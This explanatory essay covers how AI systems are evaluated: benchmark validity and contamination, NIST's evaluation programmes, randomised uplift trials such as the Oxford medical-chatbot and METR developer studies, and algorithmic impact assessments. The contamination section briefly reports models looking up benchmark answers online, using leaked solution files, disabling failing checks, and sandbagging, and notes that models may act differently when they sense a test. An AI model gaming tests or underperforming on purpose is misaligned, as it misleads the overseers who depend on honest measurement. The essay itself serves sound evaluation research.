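
Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark creators deal with such problems. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for those that mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model helped screen the results, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that remained. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The rest gave readers no statistical basis for judging whether a two-point lead was due to chance. This omission is hard to excuse because the basic calculation takes one line and needs no new data.

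More of the papers (78.2%) defined the property they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". About half the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The review includes papers only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Some of its percentages also depend on judgement. When two experts separately reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Reviewers presumably agree more easily on whether a paper includes a statistical test than on whether a definition is contested.

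### Leaked questions and scores as targets

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where benchmark questions often appear with their answers. Bean and colleagues think some questions are likely to leak into the training data even when developers act in good faith. This has probably happened with GSM8K, since models did significantly worse when other researchers gave them new questions of the same kind.

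Leakage, or "contamination", mainly weakens what we can infer from a score about anything beyond the benchmark. A model that has memorised 50 of 200 answers gets those questions right, so its benchmark accuracy is correct, but those 50 questions no longer represent questions it hasn't seen. A confidence interval doesn't reveal this problem, and running the questions again will only reproduce the inflated score.

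Models can also find answers during the test. The International Network lists cases where models searched for benchmark answers online, found solution files left in the test environment, or disabled the checks that their code was failing. Its guide suggests cutting off internet access when the task doesn't need it and scanning the records for cheating.

A score can mislead even if no test data has leaked. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers keep the methods that raise the score and drop the ones that don't, much as they use a validation set to choose between versions of a model. After a few years, the surviving methods suit that benchmark particularly well. Developers have strong incentives to score well. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. They also describe the opposite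 problem, "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on purpose. This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, where a developer would often prefer a low score.

Benchmark designers have some defences against models being trained on their questions. They can include a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps developers filter the questions out of their training data and helps others detect when they haven't. They can also keep some questions private or regularly generate new ones.

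NIST has gone further with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. In July 2026, it invited outside organisations to submit original datasets that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on them (NIST, 2026). Developers submit their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment so that the questions can't end up in anyone's training data. It plans to publish a leaderboard that gives a measure of uncertainty with each score. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme started with results from a single model.

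Keeping the data secret solves one problem but makes the test harder to check. Outsiders can't read the questions, so they have to trust NIST and the data's owners that the questions are sensible and the answer key is right. A private dataset can also be just as unrepresentative as a public one. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* page says that readers should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks, but that some generalization may be possible once the programme has many more datasets.

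### What government evaluators recommend

NIST released a draft guide to benchmarking, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to Smith's account of the draft in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when tasks are subjective or changing, or when people take part. Under the draft, evaluators should document what they want to measure and whether the benchmark measures it directly or is a proxy. They should also report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested.

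The International Network, which includes the United States, built on this draft in its July 2026 guide for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. Several of its recommendations are more specific:

- Mark every model's answers in the same way, but allow different prompts if the aim is to find out the best each model can do.
- Check a sample of a language model's marking against human judgements.
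- Read the records of failed runs, which may show that the model misunderstood the instructions or refused to answer.
- Report it if the model mentions that it might be taking a test, because it may behave differently in real use.

The guide also warns against adjusting prompts on the questions used for the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final test. This split makes the final score imprecise on a small benchmark. With 200 questions, only about 50 might remain for the final test, and a score of 80% would then have an interval of about 69% to 91%. A footnote says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages, so an evaluator with 200 questions may do better to adjust prompts on a few dozen and save the rest.

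### What an average hides

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argued that NIST's draft paid too little attention to reliability. They drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They focused mainly on agents, which use tools to carry out tasks rather than only answering questions.

An agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time has only a 17% chance of getting it right five times in a row. An average across tasks leaves out even more, because it doesn't show which tasks fail. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of the clinic's office work. One fails on every insurance refund and nothing else, so the clinic can have a person handle refunds. The other fails one time in five on every kind of task, so somebody has to check all its work. A second attempt may correct a random failure, but only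 if someone notices the failure.

The Princeton researchers ran each task five times to tell these patterns apart. They also reworded instructions, simulated technical faults and asked agents how confident they were. Among models released from early 2024 to late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Newer models have since come out, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that a more accurate model is also more reliable.

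Accuracy also counts all failures equally, so an agent that returns a result in the wrong format gets the same zero as one that deletes a database. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the researchers read full records of the agents' work and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation of the rules they had set. They also found errors in the benchmark's answer key, so an agent that confidently gave the right answer could be marked wrong and look overconfident. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, nearly every agent seemed better at predicting its own success.

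They asked NIST to make reliability a standard objective alongside capability. Their case for repeated runs is strong, and it complements AI 800-3. Repeating a test is the only direct way to find out whether a model will behave the same way again, though it can't show how the model would do on new questions.

### Is a ranking an evaluation?

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft AI 800-2, calls benchmark evaluations "a common measurement instrument". On this view, a score becomes part of an evaluation only when someone compares it with a criterion. Similarly, a thermometer reading of 39°C is a measurement, and a nurse who compares it with the normal range and decides to call a doctor is evaluating the patient. The International Network recommends baselines, such as human performance, partly because nobody can otherwise say whether 10%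 on a benchmark is strong or poor.

An answer key is a sufficient criterion under NIST's broad definition of evaluation, but it applies only to individual answers. It doesn't establish whether 160 right answers out of 200 make a good model, and people who hear that a model "was evaluated" usually assume that someone has considered that question.

Others would object that ranking is a purpose in itself and needs no further criterion. The history of the word supports them, since a bench mark was originally a groove that surveyors cut as a reference point for measuring heights, not for judging whether those heights were sufficient. Eriksson and colleagues define an AI benchmark as, among other things, a shared framework for comparing models. Research has relied on such comparisons for decades, and most of the papers in Burden and colleagues' survey of AI evaluation fall under benchmarking. Gruetzemacher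 (2024), in *NIST AI EO RFI Comments*, contrasted established work on measuring progress with a newer "evals" school, which grew out of cybersecurity and looks for dangerous capabilities.

Governments sometimes want to compare models too. When the British and American institutes assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, they compared it with other models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a chart of the results with 95% intervals. Officials can learn something about how Kimi K3 compares with its rivals from that chart, even without a pass mark.

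The objection holds in cases like this, where the criterion is "better than the alternatives". The clinic also has to know whether the best chatbot is good enough, because it can choose not to use one.

The two views give different meanings to "the model was evaluated". If ranking is enough, the sentence is true once the model has a place on a leaderboard. Vals AI uses the word this way when it announces that a new model has been "evaluated across our benchmark suite". If an evaluation needs a criterion for the model, the sentence is incomplete until someone adds what the model had to achieve. The International Network's guide also uses "an evaluation" for the set of tasks itself, so "we ran four evaluations" might mean only that the model answered four sets of questions.

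Buyers can avoid most of this confusion by asking for a fuller statement of the result. The clinic's vendor could write that its model "answered 87% of 200 medical exam questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 82% to 91%, and did better than our cheaper model on the same questions; we set no minimum score and did not test the model with patients". The board could then see that it still had to decide what score would be good enough and whether an exam was the right test.

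## What do tests with whole systems and real users add?

The vendor's exam tested only the model, but the clinic's patients will use the whole system. They will describe their symptoms in their own words, often while worried or in pain. Tests under these conditions cost more than an exam and can give a very different result. Before running one, evaluators must decide what they are testing, and people still disagree about how to distinguish a model from a system.

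### Where does the model end?

The disagreement goes back to an older meaning of "model". In Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on AI, a model is a program's representation of how the world works. It might predict that food will go off in a closed fridge, and another part of the program then decides what to do. Sun and colleagues traced most official definitions back to this textbook, mostly through the OECD. In 2019 the OECD still distinguished the model, which represented the environment, from "operational logic", which turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 it merged the two under the name "AI model". Its diagram put the model where the logic had been, but its text still described the model as a representation. By 2024 a single OECD document described models in five different ways.

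A large language model doesn't fit the old meaning well. It doesn't obviously represent anything, and it produces the answers itself. Training it to be a polite assistant makes it represent the text it learned from less accurately, since that text includes plenty of abuse, but people still consider it just as much a model.

Companies can benefit from this ambiguity. When regulators argued that Clearview AI's facial recognition system violated people's privacy, the company replied that its algorithm was a neutral model because it was separate from its database. A different problem arose in Italy, where the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 and let it return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, but personal data may have remained in the underlying model.

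Sun and colleagues propose deciding whether something belongs to the model by asking whether the system needs it to produce an answer, whether training changed it, and whether it usually stays fixed after release. The trained parameters meet all three conditions, a patient's message meets none, and the vendor's standing instructions fail the second. Evaluators can use the same questions to work out which results remain valid after a change. If the clinic updates its opening hours, the exam result is still valid, but the results for the whole system may not be. If the vendor retrains the model, both are out of date.

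### How the rest of the system changes a result

Suppose 20 of the 200 exam questions are about drug doses, and the model gets 18 of them right. The vendor's filter blocks all 20 replies, so the system scores 156 out of 200, or 78%, compared with 87% for the model alone. The clinic should use the lower figure because that is what its patients will get. Someone worried about what the model could do without its filter needs the higher one. A report that gives a single figure without mentioning the filter is of little use to either.

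Tools usually have the opposite effect. A model without access to the clinic's calendar can't book an appointment, however capable it is. For tests of agents, NAAIMES (2026), the International Network behind the July guide to benchmarking, lists three further things to consider: the agent's reliability, the scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and use tools), and the set-up of the sandbox (the closed environment where the agent works). If an evaluator builds poor scaffolding, the results may reflect the scaffolding rather than the model.

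The form of the answer can also affect the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on cases written by clinicians and reported that it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated parts of that work and found that changing the output format alone could move a model from 0% to 100% on a single case. Letting models answer in ordinary prose didn't fully solve the problem, because someone then had to convert the prose into a fixed scale of urgency, and much of the apparent weakness in natural conversation arose at that step.

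The clinic's chatbot has to choose one of four answers. If the model would otherwise write "call an ambulance unless the pain has already gone", its choice is hard to predict. The clinic should therefore test the model with the same four answers that patients will see, even if the model would perform better in another format.

### NIST's pilot with three kinds of test

In the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, NIST tested whole applications in several ways at once and published the results as report AI 700-2 (NIST, 2025). Developers submitted chatbots for one or more of three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot discusses television series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it suggests food that suits the user's diet, and in Pathfinder, it helps plan a trip. Each scenario is a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. Spoilers represent private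 or dangerous information, recipes represent personalisation problems such as harmful bias, and travel advice represents confident falsehoods.

NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- In model testing, it sent a fixed set of prompts: three about television, eight about meals and five about travel. One of the meal prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".
- In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu.
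- In field testing, people used the applications for their own purposes, such as planning a meal they might want to eat. They chatted until they felt they had what they needed and then answered a questionnaire.

An application breaks the rules if it gives out prohibited information or withholds information that it should share. Counting withheld information as a failure discourages developers from making an application look safe by having it refuse everything.

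Seven annotators reviewed 508 dialogues from these tests. NIST published example scores for three applications. Each score measures the risk that the application is not valid and reliable, up to a maximum of 10.

| Level of testing | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
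| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The Meal Planner looked far worse with fixed prompts than in field testing, while the TV application looked better. This suggests that someone who ran only the cheapest test, fixed prompts, would have worried too much about the Meal Planner and too little about the TV application, though that conclusion depends partly on how the scores are combined.

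### How the ARIA scores combine

The published figures are consistent with the following procedure. For the Meal Planner's fixed prompts, the annotators' answers to five questions gave scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30. For red teaming and field testing, the annotators' average is then averaged with the median score from the testers' own questionnaires. In the Meal Planner's field test, these two figures were 3.56 and 2.03, which gives 2.80. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores, here 6.30.

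Taking the highest score is a cautious rule because good results at one level can't offset bad results at another. But the overall score then depends on a single level. For the Meal Planner, that level was eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs, some of them much odder than most people's requests.

The TV application's field score needs more careful interpretation. Its questionnaire scores were 5.00 each for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, 1.67 for accuracy and 0 for spoilers. The field testers reported no real problem with spoilers but were lukewarm about the application's usefulness. It may have avoided spoilers so strictly that its answers contained little information. That would be a failure under NIST's rules, though probably not the one readers would expect from a high risk score in a test named TV Spoilers.

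Using the median also affects which level scores worst. If the questionnaire scores contributed their mean (3.33) instead of their median (5.00), the field score would fall from 4.29 to 3.46, and the TV application's worst score would be the 3.55 from red teaming.

The questions also differ between levels. Fixed prompts have no questionnaire because no person took part, and the annotators' scores for red teaming and field testing include some questions that the score for fixed prompts leaves out. Only five annotation questions count towards the score at all three levels. On those five, the Meal Planner averages 6.30 for fixed prompts, 3.41 for red teaming and 2.84 for field testing, so its pattern holds. The TV application averages 2.29, 3.74 and 2.88, so red teaming is its worst level and field testing is only a little worse than fixed prompts. The Meal Planner is therefore the better evidence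 that results differ between levels.

NIST warns against comparing the three applications. Each score comes from a different application doing a different task, so the difference between the Meal Planner's 6.30 and Pathfinder's 0.72 could be due to the applications, the tasks or the particular prompts. Ranking applications would require them to do the same task under the same conditions.

### What a pilot of this size can show

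The 508 dialogues produced 1,582 sets of annotations, but 964 of them were about risk and came from four people. Only 62 were about how the conversation went, and 65 were about the quality of the content. On one of the content questions, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming, and they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. The applications may have been equally good in this respect, but with so few annotations it seems more likely that the question couldn't distinguish them.

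The annotators also found it hard to judge whether an application had broken its rules. They said yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times, so 15% of these answers were undecided. NIST reports a smaller, calibrated set with 49 yeses and 218 noes. Violations made up 29% of the definite answers before calibration and 18% after it.

NIST matched the questions to the property it wanted to measure only after testing had ended. In future, it plans to do this at the design stage, add measures of uncertainty, and consider giving some questions more weight than others. For now, readers can't tell from the published scores whether a half-point gap reflects a real difference.

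The pilot shows that one team can run all three kinds of test and bring the results together, and that the results for one application can differ considerably between levels. Three examples are too few to establish which level usually gives the worst results. The field tests also lack a comparison the clinic would care about. NIST asked people whether they were likely to cook the recommended meal, but nobody planned a meal without the application, so the testers may have done just as well with a cookbook even if they liked the Meal Planner.

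### Comparing people with and without AI

The clinic can observe what a patient chooses with the chatbot or without it, but not both. A randomised trial supplies the missing comparison by letting chance alone decide who gets the chatbot. The two groups should then be alike on average in age, health, education and everything else, including things nobody measured. If their choices differ by more than chance can explain, the chatbot is the likely cause.

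This works only if everyone in the first group gets the same chatbot and nobody in the second group gets it. Both conditions are easy to meet with pills but much harder with AI.

Suppose that in the clinic's planned trial, 210 of the 300 volunteers with the chatbot (70%) choose the right level of care, and 180 of the 300 without it (60%) do. The uplift is 10 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/300 + 0.6 × 0.4/300), or about 3.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 18 points. The chatbot probably helps, but the clinic can't tell whether it helps a lot or hardly at all. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side of the estimate would take about 4,300 people in each group.

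"Uplift" is a slightly misleading name, since access to AI can also make people do worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers "treatment effect" for a result that could be positive or negative. It also notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" for improvements from one version of a model to the next, which don't involve people.

### Patients with medical chatbots

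A well-known warning about relying on model scores comes from a trial at the University of Oxford. Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, worked with different colleagues on the trial. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Each person was randomly assigned to use either one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use.

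*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites the central result that models on their own identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. These people also did no better than the control group.

The gap of at least 60 points shows how much of the models' knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. The comparison with the control group shows that access to a model gave no measurable benefit, and this is the finding that random assignment supports. The gap could have existed even if the models had helped. If the control group had scored only 10%, for example, 34% with a model would have been a large improvement, even though the models alone scored 94.9%.

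*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* offers a plausible explanation for the gap, which it calls the "preformulation gap". In most medical benchmarks, someone has already turned a patient's vague complaint into a clear case with the relevant symptoms and history. A real patient may mention a headache but forget to say that it came on suddenly. The chatbot then has to ask about this, and an exam that supplies all the facts doesn't test whether it will. The paper proposes observing whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, handles uncertainty sensibly when it recommends a level of care, and leaves a summary that a doctor could use.

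The 34.5% may not apply to people using today's products. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. The participants were also healthy people acting out a scenario. Someone who is really ill knows how the pain feels and has more reason to persist, but may also be too frightened to describe it clearly. It is unclear which matters more. Because this was a single trial, its exact figures are less certain than the general finding that users can fail to get an answer the model is able to give.

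### Software developers, twice

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, ran a trial in 2025 that randomised tasks instead of people. It recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects, who listed tasks they already needed to do and split the big ones into pieces of an hour or two. METR then randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. One developer, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser in JavaScript.

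Randomising tasks is efficient because developers differ greatly in speed. Each developer in this trial worked both with and without AI, so a fast developer couldn't distort the comparison by being assigned to one group. The design also let METR study real work on projects the developers already knew well.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer). The developers had thought AI was speeding them up. This error is a problem for any company that evaluates AI tools by asking staff whether they help.

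The result was soon out of date. In February, METR (2026) published estimates from a second trial. Among developers who had also taken part in the first, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change. METR thinks that AI probably did speed up developers by late 2025, but that the trial can't show by how much.

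Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and they could stay out of the trial or hold back the tasks for which they most wanted its help. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the 18% as the finding of a completed study, when METR itself considered the data too compromised to be reliable. The first trial had the same problem to a lesser degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant reports holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large open-ended projects, where AI might have saved more time.

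Selection of this kind can hide a big effect. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI makes no difference to 60 of them but halves the time for the other 40. Overall, AI saves 20% of the developer's time. If the developer submits only the 60 tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no time savings, which is correct for those tasks. Random assignment can't correct for this because it happens after the developer has chosen what to submit.

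METR has also surveyed technical workers, although self-reports had proved unreliable in its first trial. In the survey, which METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, or spending 67% less time on a task. The most favourable end of the interval for returning developers, 38% less time, means working about 1.6 times as fast. The survey covered different people and came later, so both results could be right. Still, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group studied, perhaps because they knew how unreliable the earlier reports had been.

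The same survey found a smaller increase in the value of people's work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. A developer might write three times as many small features without making the product three times as good. NIST lists how to define and measure AI-driven productivity as an open question, and a trial that measures only hours does not address it.

### What makes these trials difficult

METR's experience is typical of the field. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which six were mainly about biology and seven looked at how AI might help someone do serious harm.

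Control groups cause some of the worst problems. One interviewee pointed out that a patient in a drug trial who doesn't get the drug probably can't buy it elsewhere, but anyone with an internet connection can find a chatbot. If some people in the control group secretly use one, the two groups become more alike and the measured uplift shrinks. Researchers can block websites, lend out restricted laptops, or offer an "amnesty" at the end so that people can admit to cheating without a penalty. People in the same office or class may also pass on what they learned from the AI, in which case it can be better to randomise whole offices.

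A study of uplift has to define which tools its control group can use, because programmers had automatic completion long before they had chatbots, and ordinary search engines now include AI. Two studies of the same model could report different uplift if one compared it with a library and the other with a search engine. NAAIMES defines uplift relative to a "status quo", which is sensible but means that the comparison changes as the status quo does. An AI company could release a dangerous model in small steps, each adding little to what was already available, which one interviewee compared to boiling a frog.

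The AI may also change during the study. One cybersecurity researcher noticed that a model had started refusing many more requests, although it was supposedly the same model, and the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone gets an update at once, the trial still measures the effect of access to a changing product, but if only some people get it, participants are no longer all receiving the same treatment. Interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, which outside researchers can't arrange by themselves.

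Finding suitable participants is another problem. Researchers can't recruit real terrorists, so studies of biological weapons use students or scientists, whose motives and patience are different. Lawyers are expensive, so one study used law students. Results also depend on participants' skill with AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot may gain little from it today and much more after six months of practice. Researchers can give everyone the same training or report results separately by experience, but a trial run now can't measure how people will do in a few years, which a safety team often wants to know.

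Participants also know whether they have the AI, because they would soon recognize a dummy chatbot, unlike a dummy pill in a drug trial. Those who expect help may try harder or become careless. Researchers can at least hide who was in which group from the people marking the results. Whether they should try to remove the effect of expectations depends on the research question, since the clinic's real patients will have expectations too.

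These studies are often small as well. The 16 in the interviews ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. If the clinic ran its trial with 110 people, the interval would extend about 18 points either side of the estimate, and the trial could easily miss an improvement of 10 points. The result might be "no significant uplift" even if the model made a real difference. This is especially dangerous in safety work, where people may take such a result as reassurance. Studies of misuse also have to limit what participants can try, so a result covers one route to causing harm and provides little evidence about the others.

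Outsiders often can't tell how serious these problems were in a given study. One interviewee complained that developers may not say in their published summaries whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something complicated. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a bioweapons study could itself be dangerous, but there is little reason to withhold the study's length.

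On 24 November 2026, NIST released an initial draft of common guidance, SP 2400-801. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invites comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use instead of "AI". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) attributes the change to Executive Order 14434 and defines the new term with the wording of an existing legal definition of AI, so the two terms mean the same thing. Shared guidance could help most if it led researchers to agree on a few standard control groups, because readers could then at least compare uplift across studies.

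### Can cheaper tests predict dearer ones?

Paskov and colleagues say that benchmarks alone are poor predictors of AI's effects in practice, especially for economically or strategically important tasks. The Oxford trial supports this, since models that scored 94.9% on their own gave their users no measurable help. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with language models that played the patients, but this didn't predict the failures they saw with people either. In NIST's pilot, eight fixed prompts gave the Meal Planner more than twice the risk score it got in field testing, so testing with a few fixed prompts can also overstate risk.

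These results show that a score from a cheap test doesn't carry over directly to real use, but they don't show whether cheap tests rank systems correctly. A chatbot that scores 95% on an exam might still help patients more than one that scores 70%, even if both help less than their scores suggest. Researchers would have to run both kinds of test on many systems and compare the rankings. The Oxford trial had only three models, and NIST's three examples can't be ranked. Testing twenty chatbots with 300 users each would take 6,300 volunteers, even with one shared control group, and some of the chatbots would be obsolete before the study ended.

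Until someone does this, cheap tests are more useful for ruling systems out than for approving them. If a model can't recognise a heart attack from a clear and complete description, there's little reason to expect it to do better with a patient's vague one, and the clinic can drop it without recruiting anybody. If the model passes, that only justifies running a more expensive test. This reasoning is less safe when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a model may fail a cheap test only because it lacked the right tools or a skilled user.

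The expensive tests can also become cheaper. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies often introduce a product in stages anyway, since they can't give it to everyone at once. A clinic with ten branches could switch the chatbot on at five of them, chosen at random, and compare the two groups for three months before switching it on at the rest. Ten branches would give a rough answer at best, but the test would involve real patients, including some who are ill.

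## Is an impact assessment a kind of evaluation?

A comparison between ten branches could show whether patients choose better care with the chatbot, but not whether the chatbot was crowding the emergency department or nurses were being blamed for its mistakes, unless someone had thought to check. An impact assessment is a way to anticipate such effects while the clinic can still change its plans. People disagree about whether this makes it a kind of evaluation or a separate activity that draws on evaluations.

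### From dams to algorithms

Impact assessment began in environmental policy. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed in 1969, made federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. An agency that wanted to build a dam had to describe what would happen to the river and consider the alternatives. After doing so, it could still build the dam, because the law did not dictate its decision.

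Lawmakers later copied the method for privacy, human rights and police technology. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, an organisation must assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Supporters expect assessments to get designers to consider social effects while they can still change the design. They also expect a written record of the designers' reasons to make it easier to hold them responsible later.

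Assessments of AI follow much the same steps. The clinic's might go like this:

1. Describe the system and its purpose. The chatbot advises patients on how urgently to seek care and does not diagnose them.
2. Identify the people it could affect. Besides patients, these include the clinic's nurses, the staff of the emergency department, and people who can't use a chatbot and may wait longer on the phone.
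3. Estimate the effects. At 200 messages a day, a chatbot that wrongly sent one patient in twenty to the emergency department would cause ten extra visits a day.
4. Consult. The emergency nurses might say that they would hardly notice ten extra visits on a Tuesday but couldn't cope with them on a Saturday night.
5. Reduce the harm, perhaps by having a nurse phone patients back on Saturdays.
6. Decide whether to go ahead, and record who decided.
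7. Publish the assessment, and repeat it when the system or its use changes.

Only the third step looks much like a test, and before launch it is largely a forecast. The list also leaves out what happens to a patient the chatbot has already harmed. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) includes "harms and redress" as the last of its ten components of an algorithmic impact assessment.

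### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal government has turned much of this procedure into a questionnaire. Departments must complete it before they use an automated system to make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page last updated on 28 May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to manage that risk. An early version, described in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, included the question "Who collected the data for training your system?"

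Suppose a department wants a model to sort applications for a disability benefit. The maximum points below are Canada's, and the last column is invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Points for the benefit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
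| Total | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The raw score is 95 out of 169, or 56%. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% upwards. The system therefore starts at Level III, "high impact".

The department then adds up its mitigation points, out of a maximum of 77. If it has at least 80% of them, or 62 points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Here that leaves 80.75 points, or about 48%, and the system drops to Level II, "moderate impact". With 61 mitigation points, there would be no deduction and the system would stay at Level III.

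The deduction changes a system's level only if its raw score is fairly close to a boundary. For example, a raw score of 58% falls to 49%, which changes the level, but a raw score of 60% falls to 51% and stays in the same level.

The level determines what the department has to do next. The number of experts in the table below comes from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other duties come from an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so some details may have changed.

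| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | A person | A person |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check on completion |

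So with the drop from 56% to 48%, the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision on each application. This may be reasonable if the mitigation points reflect real protection, such as an appeals process that works. But consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points. A department could score nothing for consultation and still get the deduction by earning the other 67 points, which is 87% of the total.

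A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where a low score means less credit. It has the opposite effect for risk questions, because a department that knows little about its system can get a lower risk score than one that has investigated and found problems.

Peer review should catch some of this. Reviewers check the answers against the department's documents, confirm the level, and pause the review if they find discrepancies. The Government of Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes a review by data scientists from the foreign ministry of a system that the immigration department had built to speed up some work permit decisions. However, Level I systems need no peer review, so a system wrongly scored as Level I doesn't get the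 check most likely to reveal the mistake.

### An international standard

Organisations elsewhere can use the international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). It gives guidance on when to assess a system, who should be responsible, how to analyse and report the results, who approves them, and how to monitor the system afterwards. The documentation should cover unintended as well as intended uses, and benefits as well as harms.

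Canada has one scale for all its departments, whereas under the ISO standard each organisation sets its own thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and the size of an impact. This flexibility helps the standard suit both a bank and a toy company, but two companies' "high impact" ratings may not be comparable. A company could also set its thresholds so high that nothing it sells reaches them.

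The impact assessment standard comes from SC 42, the committee that may one day receive NIST's proposal on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). If that proposal succeeds, SC 42 will have separate standards for TEVV and impact assessment, which suggests that they are separate activities. But the standard's French title translates "impact assessment" as *évaluation de l'impact*, which suggests that it is a kind of evaluation.

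### The dispute over the word

The argument for including impact assessment is that people evaluate things to learn about their effects. The clinic wants patients to get the right care, and the exam, the week of red teaming and the user trial are all ways of finding out whether the chatbot will help them get it. Someone from public policy would find it strange to leave effects out, since impact is one of the OECD's criteria for evaluating a programme.

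People who distinguish impact assessment from evaluation often point to differences in method. In its notes on terminology, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares assessments to essay exams and evaluations to standardised tests. Assessors can discover what matters as they go, while evaluators fix their criteria in advance so they can compare cases. The paper still calls its own subject "evaluation", and says researchers can make either kind of work comparable.

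This contrast describes a real difference in method, but it doesn't match the names people use. By this standard, Canada's assessment is an evaluation because it consists of fixed questions with fixed points. The clinic's nurse spent a week looking for anything alarming in the chatbot's advice, which would count as an assessment even though people would call it an evaluation.

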